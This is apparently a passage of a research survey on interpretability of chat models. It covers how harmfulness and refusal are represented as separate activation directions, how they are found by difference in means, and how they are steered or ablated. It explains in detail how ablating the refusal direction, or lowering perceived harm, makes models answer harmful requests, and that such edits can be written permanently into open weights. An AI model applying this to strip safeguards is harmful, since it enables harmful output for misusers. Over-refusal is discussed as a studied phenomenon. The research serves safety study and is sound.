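# Steering a language model's judgment of harm versus steering its refusal

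## How directions inside a language model are found and steered

Developers train chat models to answer ordinary requests and decline harmful ones. A model may decline because it has registered the request as harmful, or because some word in the request triggers the usual apology even though nothing else inside the model marks the request as dangerous. An intervention could therefore suppress the refusal and leave the judgment of harm alone, or it could lower the judgment itself, so that the rest of the network processes a harmful request as harmless and the model doesn't refuse it.

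Researchers use the same techniques to steer a model's judgment of harm and its refusal. They treat a property such as harmfulness as a direction in the space of the model's activations, find that direction by comparing examples, and then shift the activations along it.

### The residual stream and two token positions

A language model splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vector then goes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it:

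$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^{l} + \text{MLP}^{l}$$

Here $h_t^{l}$ is the activation of token $t$ after layer $l$. The attention term (Attn) brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP term, a small network inside the layer, processes each token's vector separately. The residual stream is this running sum. Since layers only add to it, a change made at layer 10 is still part of layer 20's input.

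Before a chat model receives the user's text, software wraps it in a chat template, a set of fixed markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends and where the reply should start. Llama 2's template puts a single closing marker after the user's text. Llama 3's template adds an end-of-turn marker and then a header that marks the start of the assistant's reply. The tokens that follow the user's text, called post-instruction tokens, are the same for every request, but their activations differ because attention lets each token draw on all the tokens before it and none of the tokens after it.

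Researchers can examine a model's activations at two positions once it has read the whole request. The last instruction token is the final token of the user's own text, and the activation there cannot yet reflect the template markers that follow. The last post-instruction token comes just before the model writes its first word. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the two positions in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, first testing whether the markers affect refusal. Removing the markers lowered the refusal rate on a set of plainly harmful instructions from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 8B, from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2 7B, and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2 7B. At least some of the refusal therefore depends on tokens that contain no information about the request. Zhao and colleagues argue that the model encodes harmfulness mainly at the first position and refusal mainly at the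 second.

### Computing a direction and moving along it

The usual way to find a direction is the difference in means. A researcher collects prompts that have the property, $\mathcal{D}^{+}$, and a contrasting set that lacks it, $\mathcal{D}^{-}$, runs the model on all of them, and records the activation at one chosen layer and one chosen token position. The direction is the first average minus the second:

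$$v = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}^{+}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}^{+}} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}^{-}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}^{-}} h(x)$$

Dividing $v$ by its length gives the unit vector $\hat v$. To compare two directions, or a direction and an activation, researchers use cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The residual stream of Qwen 2.5 14B holds 5,120 numbers per token. In a space that large, two random vectors are almost always nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity typically around 0.014 or −0.014. A cosine similarity of 0.1 is therefore small, but larger than one would expect from chance.

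Steering by addition shifts the activation by a chosen amount $\alpha$, and a negative $\alpha$ lowers the property. Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction:

$$h' = h + \alpha \hat v \qquad\qquad h' = h - \hat v\,(\hat v \cdot h)$$

In a toy model with two numbers per token, suppose two harmful prompts have activations (4, 6) and (6, 4), and two harmless ones have (1, 2) and (3, 0). The averages are (5, 5) and (2, 1), so the difference in means is (3, 4), which has length 5 and unit vector (0.6, 0.8). A new request with activation (6, 3) has a component of 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 3 = 6 along this direction, and its cosine with the direction is about 0.89. The new request looks harmful because its component is closer to the harmful average's component of 7 than to the harmless average's component of 2.

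Adding the direction with $\alpha = -4$ moves the request to (3.6, −0.2), whose component is 2, the same as the average harmless prompt's. Ablation moves it to (2.4, −1.8), whose component is 0. Ablation needs no choice of strength, but it sets every prompt's component to 0, which in this example is below the harmless average. Subtraction can move a prompt to the harmless average, or well past it if $\alpha$ is too large in magnitude. At high strengths, the model's text becomes incoherent.

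Both operations require white-box access, which means being able to read and overwrite activations while the model runs. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, such as one from the Llama, Qwen or Gemma families, on their own hardware has this access, as does a company that hosts its own closed model. Someone who uses a hosted model through a chat window or programming interface does not, because they can only send and receive text. Prompts change the activations, but the user cannot set the activations directly. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence against attackers with this limited access, who can write any prompt but cannot touch the weights. Someone who has the weights can also write an ablation into them permanently, and people who later run the edited copy don't need to know anything about steering.

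### One direction that controls refusal

Most later work starts from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024). They ran a small set of harmful and harmless instructions through 13 open-source chat models of up to 72 billion parameters and took the difference between the mean activations for the two groups at the post-instruction tokens. In every model they found one direction that controlled refusal. Ablating it at all layers and token positions stopped the model from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it at a single layer made the model refuse harmless ones.

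Other researchers have found much the same result. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, computed a direction of this kind from prompts in ten widely used languages. Before any intervention, Qwen2.5-7B refused 85.6% of harmful prompts in those languages, Llama-3.1-8B 83.5% and Gemma-2-9B 94.5%. Ablating the direction at a middle layer reduced the refusal rate to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two. Ablating it outside the middle layers reduced refusals much less.

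Arditi and colleagues also found that the ablation had only small effects on standard benchmarks, except for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found that ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered TruthfulQA scores from 61.1 to 52.8 for Gemma 2 9B and from 63.1 to 58.7 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

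A switch that works need not be the only switch, and Wollschläger and colleagues went looking for others. They did not average activations. They started from a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent towards three goals: ablating the vector should make the model answer harmful prompts, adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones, and ablating it on harmless prompts should leave the output as it was. They then extended the search from one vector to a set of basis vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ at right angles to each other, and asked that every mixture with non-negative weights should work too:

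$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;\Big|\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

They call such a region a concept cone. To test one, they drew 256 vectors from it and ablated each in turn. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. As they added dimensions to a cone, its weakest vectors became less effective, and this happened sooner in small models than in large ones.

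Two directions at right angles can still affect each other. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating a refusal-controlling vector at right angles to the difference-in-means direction also weakened the difference-in-means direction in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence, under which ablating one direction must leave the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions met this criterion and still controlled refusal. Each had a weaker effect than the one before, but in Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more of them together worked better than ablating the original single direction.

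These mechanisms may be less distinct than the geometry suggests. The search used example answers and refusals as training targets, and Wollschläger and colleagues generated these by steering with the difference-in-means direction. Every new direction was therefore trained to reproduce the effects of the old one, and they name these shared targets as a limitation.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests, incomplete requests and requests the model cannot support. The directions differ, but ablating one built from a mixture of all 11 suppresses refusal broadly, so they have a large component in common. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that ablating one universal direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. The single direction seems best understood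 as an effective way to control refusal. Ablation experiments alone cannot show whether removing it also changes how harmful the model judges a request to be, because the model would answer whether it had stopped recognizing harm or had only lost the ability to refuse.

### Scoring the answer

All these percentages depend on how researchers decided whether a model had refused. The easiest method is to search the answer for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". Zhao and colleagues followed common practice and scored most of their experiments this way. The method is fast, anyone can repeat it, and it is good enough for some questions. For example, when researchers add a direction to harmless prompts to see whether refusals appear, refusal phrases are roughly what they are looking for.

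The absence of listed refusal phrases is much weaker evidence that the model has helped the user. The model may produce garbled text because the steering was too strong, repeat the question, or talk about something nearby and safe. It may also refuse in words that aren't on the list, and steering can cause this. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), adding a harmful-minus-normal direction to Gemma-2-9B-IT on questions about the model itself raised the rate of content-safety words from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, but changed only the vocabulary of the model's refusals, not whether it refused.

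Suppose that after an intervention, a model responds to 90 of 100 harmful requests without a refusal phrase, but 30 of those responses are gibberish and another 20 are off topic. The model complied with only 40 requests, so reporting a 90% attack success rate because 90 responses lacked a refusal phrase would overstate compliance.

A second method is to have another language model judge whether an answer is a refusal. Aziz and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to label refusals in 23 languages. They checked 600 of its labels against human ones, and 92.5% matched. The model more often mislabeled a non-refusal as a refusal than the reverse, so the reported refusal rates are probably somewhat high. A judge model handles paraphrase better than a phrase list does, but a label of "refused" or "not refused" still does not distinguish a useful answer from a useless one. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026)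 reports that phrase lists were less reliable for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they reply, and uses a safety score instead.

Graded scoring comes closest to measuring compliance, meaning an answer that supplies what the user asked for. Wollschläger and colleagues scored their ablation experiments with StrongREJECT, a judge model trained to rate how much an answer helps with a harmful request. They used phrase matching when they induced refusals on 128 harmless instructions, so the paper's two scores measure different things.

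### One construction under two names

The terminology can also mislead, because papers give different names to directions computed the same way. Aziz and colleagues subtract the average activation of harmless prompts from that of harmful prompts at the final token and call the result a harmfulness direction. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) does the same with 450 prompts of each kind but calls the result a refusal direction. Wollschläger and colleagues use both names within a few paragraphs. Zhao and colleagues note that earlier papers often assumed that the refusal direction encodes harmfulness, in which case the choice of name would hardly matter.

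*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) also builds a "refusal direction", but from the contrast between prompts that the model refused and prompts that it did not, rather than between harmful and harmless prompts. This makes little difference with a well-behaved model, since it refuses nearly all the harmful prompts. The two contrasts group prompts differently when the model answers harmful requests or refuses harmless ones.

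The token position and the contrasting prompts together show which property a paper's direction represents. Chua and colleagues state that the same harmful and harmless prompts yield a refusal direction at the post-instruction token and a harmfulness direction at the last token of the instruction. Zhao and colleagues also drew both directions largely from the same refused harmful prompts and accepted harmless ones, so their two directions differ mainly because of token position. From here on, "harmfulness direction" means the difference in means between harmful and harmless requests at the last instruction token, and "refusal direction" means the difference in means between refused and accepted requests at the last post-instruction token, whatever label a paper uses.

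## Evidence that harmfulness and refusal are represented separately

Researchers compute the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction from nearly the same prompts. To show that the two directions represent different properties, they need cases where a model answers a request it judges harmful or refuses one it judges harmless, and such cases are rare in a well-trained model.

### Why ordinary prompts mix the two properties

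Suppose a researcher collects 100 harmful requests that the model refuses and 100 harmless ones that it answers, then takes the difference between the groups' mean activations. That difference reflects everything that distinguishes the groups, including both harmfulness and whether the model is about to refuse. Because these two properties coincide on every prompt, the researcher can't tell how much of the resulting direction comes from each, and adding more prompts of the same two kinds would not help.

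An invented model makes the problem concrete. Let each activation have two numbers, the first recording harmfulness and the second recording refusal, although the researcher doesn't know this. The four possible kinds of request have these average activations:

| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | (3, 1) | (3, −1) |
| Harmless request | (−3, 1) | (−3, −1) |

Ordinary prompts fill only the top-left and bottom-right cells. The difference between those cells is (3, 1) − (−3, −1) = (6, 2). Subtracting it would lower both harmfulness and refusal, but mostly harmfulness, whether a researcher called it a harmfulness direction or a refusal direction.

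The other two cells let us separate harmfulness from refusal. If we compare only requests the model refuses, harmful minus harmless gives (3, 1) − (−3, 1) = (6, 0). If we compare only harmful requests, refused minus answered gives (3, 1) − (3, −1) = (0, 2).

Researchers often leave out the model's mistakes, which are the harmful requests it answers and the harmless ones it refuses. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* searches for refusal features using only refused harmful prompts and answered harmless ones, to avoid cases where the model already behaves abnormally. This gives cleaner data, but a feature found this way could track either harmfulness or refusal.

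*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares the harm and refusal directions in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. When both directions came from the instruction token and from overlapping sets of prompts, their cosine similarity was 0.977 (on standardized activations). Reblitz-Richardson calls a match of this kind close to tautological. The cosine similarity between the harm direction at the instruction token and the refusal direction further downstream was only 0.16.

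### Where the model's mistakes fall

Zhao and colleagues' first clue was that models refused less often after the post-instruction tokens were removed. They suggest that a model may not form a refusal until it reaches these template tokens, and they connect this with an earlier hypothesis that safety training anchors refusal there.

The drop is weak evidence on its own, because chat models learn to refuse with the template in place, and a prompt without it is unfamiliar input. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, saw a similar drop in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. After a closer look, they attributed it to the unfamiliar input, and not necessarily to a missing refusal signal. Some of the responses that replaced refusals also didn't comply with the request. For example, when asked for a tutorial on tricking people into things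 they don't want to do, Llama 2 without its closing marker introduced some magicians' techniques.

The model's mistakes make a better test. Zhao and colleagues assembled harmful and harmless requests, both refused and accepted. The refused harmful requests came from AdvBench and JailbreakBench, two standard collections of plainly harmful instructions. Models refuse almost everything in those collections, so to find harmful requests that were accepted, they also searched SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 categories of harm, including some that models often answer. The refused harmless requests came from XSTest, a set of innocent questions that contain alarming words. Llama 3, for example, declined to explain how to "strangle options", a trading strategy. The accepted harmless requests came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and from the XSTest questions that the model answered.

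At each layer and token position, they averaged the activations of the refused harmful requests and of the accepted harmless requests. They then scored the mistakes by which average they were closer to:

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

A positive score means that the activation is closer to the average for refused harmful requests than to the average for accepted harmless ones. An accepted harmful request is harmful like the first group and accepted like the second, so the sign of its score shows whether harmfulness or acceptance affects the activation more at that position.

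In the invented model, an accepted harmful request at (3, −1) has a cosine of 0.8 with the refused harmful average and −0.8 with the accepted harmless one. Its score is 0.8 − (−0.8) = 1.6, because harmfulness produces larger differences than refusal at this token. At a different token, refusal might produce the larger differences. If the averages there were (1, 3) and (−1, −3) and the same request were at (1, −3), its score would be −1.6.

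At the last instruction token, harmful requests that the model wrongly accepted mostly grouped with the refused harmful ones, and harmless requests that it wrongly refused mostly grouped with the accepted harmless ones, in all three models and across layers. At the last post-instruction token, both kinds of mistake instead grouped with the requests that had received the same response. This grouping appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama 2.

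Zhao and colleagues also tried the two tokens before the last instruction token and every template token after it. In averages over layers 9 to 20, only the last instruction token grouped both kinds of mistake by harmfulness in all three models.

Each request gets a harmfulness score from the last instruction token and a refusal score from the last post-instruction token, both averaged over all layers. In Llama 2, requests with higher harmfulness scores usually had higher refusal scores too. The clear exception was harmless requests that the model refused, which had low harmfulness scores. Many harmful requests that the model accepted had positive harmfulness scores, but some didn't, so Llama 2 may answer some harmful requests because it doesn't represent them as harmful.

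All the over-refused questions come from XSTest, as do some of the questions behind the accepted harmless average. Shared phrasing could therefore partly explain why the over-refused questions are close to that average at the last instruction token. Such surface cues are also a problem for harm-detection probes. It is harder for phrasing to explain why the same questions fall in the opposite cluster a few tokens later. Zhao and colleagues also note that the clusters probably overlap and that zero may not be the right boundary between them, which matters most for requests with scores near zero.

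### The angle between the two directions

In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions have an average cosine similarity of about 0.1. For comparison, the average cosine similarity with the refusal direction is 0.57 for the activations of held-out refused requests and −0.14 for those of accepted requests. By that standard 0.1 is low, although it is higher than two random vectors of that size would usually have.

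Other groups have found similar angles. Chua and colleagues report separable directions in five model families, with an overlap that varies by layer. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) compares a multilingual model's harm direction with the change in the residual stream that accompanies a refusal. The absolute cosine between them was at most 0.10 at every layer. Harmful and harmless prompts were furthest apart at layer 9, while the change that accompanied refusal grew from a length of 2.2 at layer 4 to a peak of 81.7 at layer 18. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) studies conversations where an attacker works towards a harmful request over several turns. It also finds weak cosine similarity between the two representations and calls them "partially distinct".

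Low cosines between the harmfulness and refusal directions are weaker evidence of separate representation than they seem. Reblitz-Richardson estimated how many dimensions the activations effectively vary along, and found only 8 to 15 in each of four models at the token where the model is about to reply. At the tokens of the text itself, the figure was above 33 in the three models for which it is given. Moral content is readable at the text tokens, whereas the refusal direction exists only in the lower-dimensional activations at the end. Reblitz-Richardson therefore argues that the architecture favours near-right angles between content and decision directions, so they should be expected. The argument is about moral content in general, but it should also apply to the harmfulness direction, since that direction comes from a text token too.

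A direction can also be almost at right angles to harmfulness and have no useful effect. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studies prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer. It searches for a direction that separates refusal from compliance in the tokens the model then generates. The best candidate at layer 12 had a cosine of 0.06 with the harm direction. It distinguished refusal from compliance with an AUC of 0.648, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.640 for the harm direction.

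Under a strong attack, adding this candidate direction restored refusal on at most 7% of harmful requests. Adding the harm direction at the same layer did restore refusal, though not selectively, and a random vector of equal length restored none. These measurements were taken in the model's answer after an attack had begun, so they don't contradict the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found in the prompt. They do show that a small cosine between two directions needs support from an intervention before it counts as evidence that the model represents harmfulness and refusal separately.

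### Steering harmless requests towards refusal

Zhao and colleagues first added each direction to harmless requests and counted refusal phrases. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction made the model refuse up to 94% of harmless requests (at layer 9), and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100% (at layer 11). In Qwen2 and Llama 2, the harmfulness direction was much less effective than the refusal direction, even at its best layers (13 in Qwen2 and 9 in Llama 2). Zhao and colleagues speculate that models use the harmfulness signal when deciding whether to refuse, but that it is sometimes not enough by itself.

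These results are what we would expect if the model refuses requests because it judges them harmful. They would fit equally well if the harmfulness direction were a weaker version of the refusal direction, because both push the reply toward refusal. To distinguish between these explanations, we need a task in which perceiving more harm leads the model to use less refusal-like language.

### The reply inversion test

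The reply inversion test asks the model about a request instead of asking it to carry the request out. The prompt states the request, asks whether it could cause harm, and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The model therefore has to report harm with a word that normally opens a helpful answer, and report no harm with a word that resembles a refusal.

When a user wants to make a cake, the model without steering answers "No", meaning the request is not harmful. Adding the harmfulness direction should make the request look dangerous and change the answer to "Certainly", and in Qwen2 the answers to harmless requests started to flip this way. If the refusal direction also represented harm, adding it should have had the same effect, but the model generally kept answering "No".

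When a user wants to make a bomb, the unsteered model answers "Certainly", meaning that the request is harmful. Subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", as expected if the request now looked harmless, but subtracting the refusal direction did not change it. Zhao and colleagues also show in their conference slides that adding the refusal direction produces "No". This "No" is probably a refusal rather than a judgment that the request is harmless, since strengthening refusal should not make a request for a bomb look safe.

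| Steering | Harmless request (unsteered answer "No") | Harmful request (unsteered answer "Certainly") |
|---|---|---|
| Add harmfulness | Changes to "Certainly" | Already "Certainly" |
| Subtract harmfulness | Already "No" | Changes to "No" |
| Add refusal | Mostly stays "No" | Changes to "No" |
| Subtract refusal | Tends towards "Certainly" | Mostly stays "Certainly" |

The earlier steering experiment is the best evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than make agreeable words more likely. The whole table could be explained if it did only that and the refusal direction made those words less likely, but a direction that only encouraged agreement would not make Llama 3 refuse 94% of harmless requests. The harmfulness direction makes the model refuse when asked to act on a request and answer "Certainly" when asked whether the request is harmful, and a change in perceived harmfulness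 would explain both. The evidence is strongest for Llama 3, which showed both effects clearly, and weaker for Qwen2, where the harmfulness direction was less able to produce refusals.

Zhao and colleagues got similar results with two other questions: whether the prompt encourages wrongdoing and whether it conflicts with ethical standards. They also repeated the test on harmless requests with harmful-minus-harmless directions computed at neighbouring tokens. In both Qwen2 and Llama 3, the direction from the last instruction token changed the most answers, which agrees with the clustering results. How well the steering worked also depended on which category of harm they used to compute the direction.

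### How far the inversion test can be trusted

Zhao and colleagues added the two directions to different tokens. They added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the inversion question, so that it would change only the model's judgment of the request. They added the refusal direction to every input token, including the template, because it had almost no effect when added only to the instruction. The main comparison therefore varies both the direction and its location. Location could account for some of the difference, because a vector added right up to the point where the model generates its first word can affect that word more directly.

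When steering was restricted to tokens before the question, the harmfulness direction changed the model's answers, but the refusal direction hardly did. Adding the harmfulness direction to the template tokens as well would complete the comparison.

The refusal rate is based on refusal phrases in the ordinary steering experiments, but on "No" answers in the inversion test. In an online discussion of the work, a reader objected that answering "No" is not refusing, because a model that refused would decline to answer. On this view, the refusal direction failed to produce a refusal, which might undermine the claim that it controls refusal at all. The reader did not think this detracted from the test's main purpose of showing that only the harmfulness direction elicits "Certainly".

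The researchers confirmed that the plotted rate was how often the model answered "No". They said the direction was named for its effect, since steering along it makes the model produce words that express refusal, with the context determining which words. They accepted that this may be shallower than the "true refusal" the reader had in mind. When the reader asked what would happen if the prompt did not demand one of two words, the researchers replied that the outputs could be mixed, with the model sometimes ignoring the question and declining to answer, and sometimes giving something close to "No". They thought it worth discussing whether language models represent declining to answer as a concept, or whether refusal is just the production of refusal words.

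The objection limits what the test can show about the refusal direction, but it doesn't weaken the evidence about harmfulness. The test still indicates that the refusal direction doesn't determine the model's judgment of harm. But a preference for negative words would produce the same answers, so the test doesn't show that the direction represents a decision to refuse. Arditi and colleagues' ablation experiments are better evidence that it does, because losing a preference for the word "No" would hardly be enough to make a model answer harmful requests.

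Zhao and colleagues also worded the inversion question differently for different models, because some models ignored it and answered the original request. For Llama 3, they asked whether complying with the request would be harmful. Adapting the wording to each model is reasonable when small models follow instructions poorly, but it gives the hypothesis more chances to be confirmed than one fixed question would.

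All three models had 7 or 8 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof and warn that it may not generalize to larger models. Chua and colleagues have since extended their own analysis of the two directions to two larger models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, but without repeating the inversion test.

Reblitz-Richardson ran a version of this experiment in a single-author preprint from September 2026, with mixed results. Adding a harm direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama result failed a stricter check that set the steering vectors to equal lengths and included a random direction for comparison. In that check, the harm direction flipped no replies and pushed them towards "safe". Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases the causal claim on Qwen alone. An earlier attempt with the raw difference in means had also shown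 no effect, which Reblitz-Richardson attributes to the size of the vector.

The failure on Llama 3.1 8B deserves some weight because that model is closely related to Llama 3 8B, for which Zhao and colleagues report a clear effect. The outcome seems to depend considerably on steering strength. A replication would ideally report results at a range of strengths, each compared with a random vector of the same length.

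### Harm and refusal features in sparse autoencoders

A difference in means combines everything that distinguishes two sets of prompts into one vector. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into smaller parts. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation $h$ from a large dictionary of vectors, called features, using only a few of them at a time:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i(h)\, d_i$$

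Here $d_i$ is the vector for feature $i$, $a_i(h)$ is how active that feature is, and $b$ is a constant. Most of the $a_i$ are zero for any given token. A researcher can guess what a feature represents by reading the passages that activate it most. In one example from Yeo and colleagues, a feature for risky behaviour is active on the word "overdosing".

Yeo and colleagues used existing autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. At each layer, they selected the 10 features closest in direction to the refusal direction. They then estimated how much each contributed to a reply that begins with "I", as in "I cannot help", and kept the 20 most influential across all layers. They did this separately for seven categories of harm, such as fraud and physical harm, choosing categories in which the models refused more than 80% of requests.

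Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in the lists for all seven categories. Yeo and colleagues treat these shared features as refusal features and the rest, which are more category-specific, as harm features.

To test this division, they suppressed one group of features by multiplying its activity by a negative number and held the other group at its original values. A classifier then judged whether the model had produced the harmful content. Suppressing the shared features made the model produce harmful content far more often than suppressing the category-specific ones did, even on requests from the matching category. In Llama, suppressing the category-specific features had little effect.

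That result makes sense if the harm features contribute to refusal through the refusal features, which Yeo and colleagues had frozen. It would be puzzling if the harm features had their own route to refusal. In a second experiment, they suppressed the harm features, let the refusal features respond, and measured the refusal features on the template tokens, where they are most active. As a control, they suppressed 100 times as many randomly chosen features.

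| | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in refusal features after suppressing harm features | 48% | 51% |
| Fall in refusal features after suppressing random features | 5% | 19% |
| Fall in probability of "I" after suppressing harm features | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Fall in probability of "I" after suppressing random features | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Suppressing the harm features roughly halved the activity of the refusal features in both models. This is direct evidence that features tied to dangerous content drive later features that bring about refusal. The refusal features also peak on the template tokens, which agrees with the positions that Zhao and colleagues identified. However, the two kinds of features don't divide perfectly by position. In Gemma, adversarial rewording changed the harm features mainly on the final template tokens, where Yeo and colleagues think these features may influence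 refusal directly.

The labels are the weakest part of this study. Yeo and colleagues sorted the features by how many categories shared them and by how well suppressing them removed refusals. A feature for general harmfulness would also appear in every category's list, and their method would label it a refusal feature. They did find features for broad ideas, such as violence and legal terminology, that several but not all seven categories shared.

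The selection also started from a refusal direction computed by subtracting activations on harmless instructions from those on harmful ones, which reintroduces the original confound. The refusal features had an average cosine similarity of 0.23 with that direction and the harm features 0.19, so the direction hardly distinguishes the two groups. The autoencoders had also been trained on the base models, before any chat training. When Yeo and colleagues trained Gemma's autoencoders further on chat data, the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and its reconstruction rose from 0.86 to 0.98.

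The second experiment measured refusal features and the probability of "I", neither of which is a judgment of harm. It therefore does not show whether a model with suppressed harm features would still call the request harmful if asked. The inversion test measures this.

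## What happens when perceived harmfulness is lowered instead of refusal

The reply inversion test shows that steering can make a model answer that a harmful request is harmless, but not what the model does when a user simply makes the request. A model that no longer registers the harm might carry out the request, misread it, or refuse for some other reason. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, raising the harmfulness signal did not always make models refuse, so lowering it may not always make them comply.

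### Three possible outcomes

When perceived harmfulness is lowered, the model may comply fluently and without warnings. We would expect this if the harmfulness direction encodes only an evaluation of the request, and the model's representation of what the user wants doesn't depend on it. The compliance might also read more naturally than it does after refusal ablation, because a model that has lost its refusal direction may still represent the request as harmful and add disclaimers to its answer.

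The model might instead answer a harmless reading of the request. A direction computed from harmful and harmless prompts may also reflect differences in topic, so subtracting it could change how the model interprets the request. Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's car without the key, and the model explains how to call a locksmith. The answer is coherent and contains no refusal phrases, but it doesn't supply what the user asked for.

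The model might also go on refusing because of other cues. Models already refuse some requests that they represent as harmless, such as the over-refused XSTest questions, and a harmful request whose harmfulness signal has dropped may look much like one of those. As a simple illustration, let a model refuse whenever

$$r = 0.5H + C > 1$$

where $H$ is perceived harmfulness and $C$ is the strength of all other cues. A request with $H = 3$ and $C = 0.5$ has $r = 2$, so the model refuses it. If we lower $H$ to 0, $r$ falls to 0.5 and the model answers. A request with the same $H$ but $C = 2$ starts at $r = 3.5$ and falls only to 2, so the model still refuses. Pushing $H$ below −2 would end the refusal, but a push that large may also make the text incoherent.

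Real models probably differ in how much each cue affects refusal. Reblitz-Richardson examined four models and found that refusal depends on harm in OLMo and GPT-OSS. The evidence is causal for OLMo but only correlational for GPT-OSS. In a third model, refusal depends on moral content more broadly, and the result for the fourth was indeterminate. Lowering perceived harmfulness alone should have less effect on refusal in a model like the third. Chua and colleagues found that one prompt-based attack lowers the harmfulness signal below zero while activating the refusal signal, so the two can move in opposite directions.

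### What an experiment would have to measure

Counting refusals can't distinguish these outcomes. The table also lists broken text and compliance with warnings attached, both of which an experimenter has to rule out.

| Outcome | Refuses | Coherent | Supplies what was asked | Acknowledges harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent compliance without warnings | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Compliance with warnings | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
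| Answer to a harmless reading | No | Yes | No | No |
| Continued refusal | Yes | Yes | No | Often |
| Broken text | No | No | No | No |

Counting only refusals would make every row except continued refusal a success. *INSEP* (2026), which presents a defence against removing refusal, uses a scheme that covers most of the columns. One model judges, yes or no, whether each reply refuses, whether it is coherent, and whether it directly attempts the request instead of dodging it. A different model scores harm, so one judge's errors don't affect both the safety and quality scores.

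For the last column, *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) has separate labels for harmful help that acknowledges the harm and harmful help that doesn't. An answer that includes a warning still counts as harmful help if it helps elsewhere, and responses that are merely repetitive or unclear count as neither refusal nor compliance. The labels describe only the text, and a model can represent a request as harmful without mentioning the harm, so the absence of a warning does not prove that perceived harmfulness fell.

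A model can stop refusing and still often fail to comply. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), which studies models whose refusal direction has been removed, 16.8% of all responses were neither refusals nor harmful according to one classifier. The share labelled harmful also depends on the classifier. Among the responses that weren't refusals, it was 75.1% with that classifier and 55.8% with another.

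An experimenter would also need to check that the steering lowered the model's perception of harm. If the steered model still classifies the request as harmful when asked, a refusal shows only that the steering failed. If the refusal signal fell along with the harmfulness signal, either drop could have caused the model to comply. The experiment would need a random vector of equal length as a control.

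### Suppressing recognition, refusal or both

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct test in *Knowing without Acting*. They use a recognition axis and an execution axis, which are meant to capture the same two properties as the harmfulness and refusal directions but are constructed differently. For the recognition axis, they first disabled the attention heads (the parallel units that make up a layer's attention term) most responsible for refusal, then trained a classifier to separate harmful from harmless prompts. With those heads disabled, the model's upcoming refusal should contribute little to the axis. The execution axis captures what the heads add on harmful prompts beyond what they add on harmless ones.

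Wu and colleagues then suppressed recognition, refusal or both in three models. They used harmful prompts from JailbreakBench and from MaliciousInstruct, a collection of mostly procedural questions, and assessed the answers with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier. Each cell below gives the share of prompts that led to a harmful answer, first for JailbreakBench and then for MaliciousInstruct.

| Signal suppressed | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
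|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% / 2% | 44% / 66% | 18% / 4% |
| Recognition only | 24% / 14% | 98% / 88% | 94% / 44% |
| Recognition and refusal | 90% / 89% | 92% / 92% | 70% / 64% |
| Refusal only | 80% / 90% | 82% / 98% | 76% / 94% |

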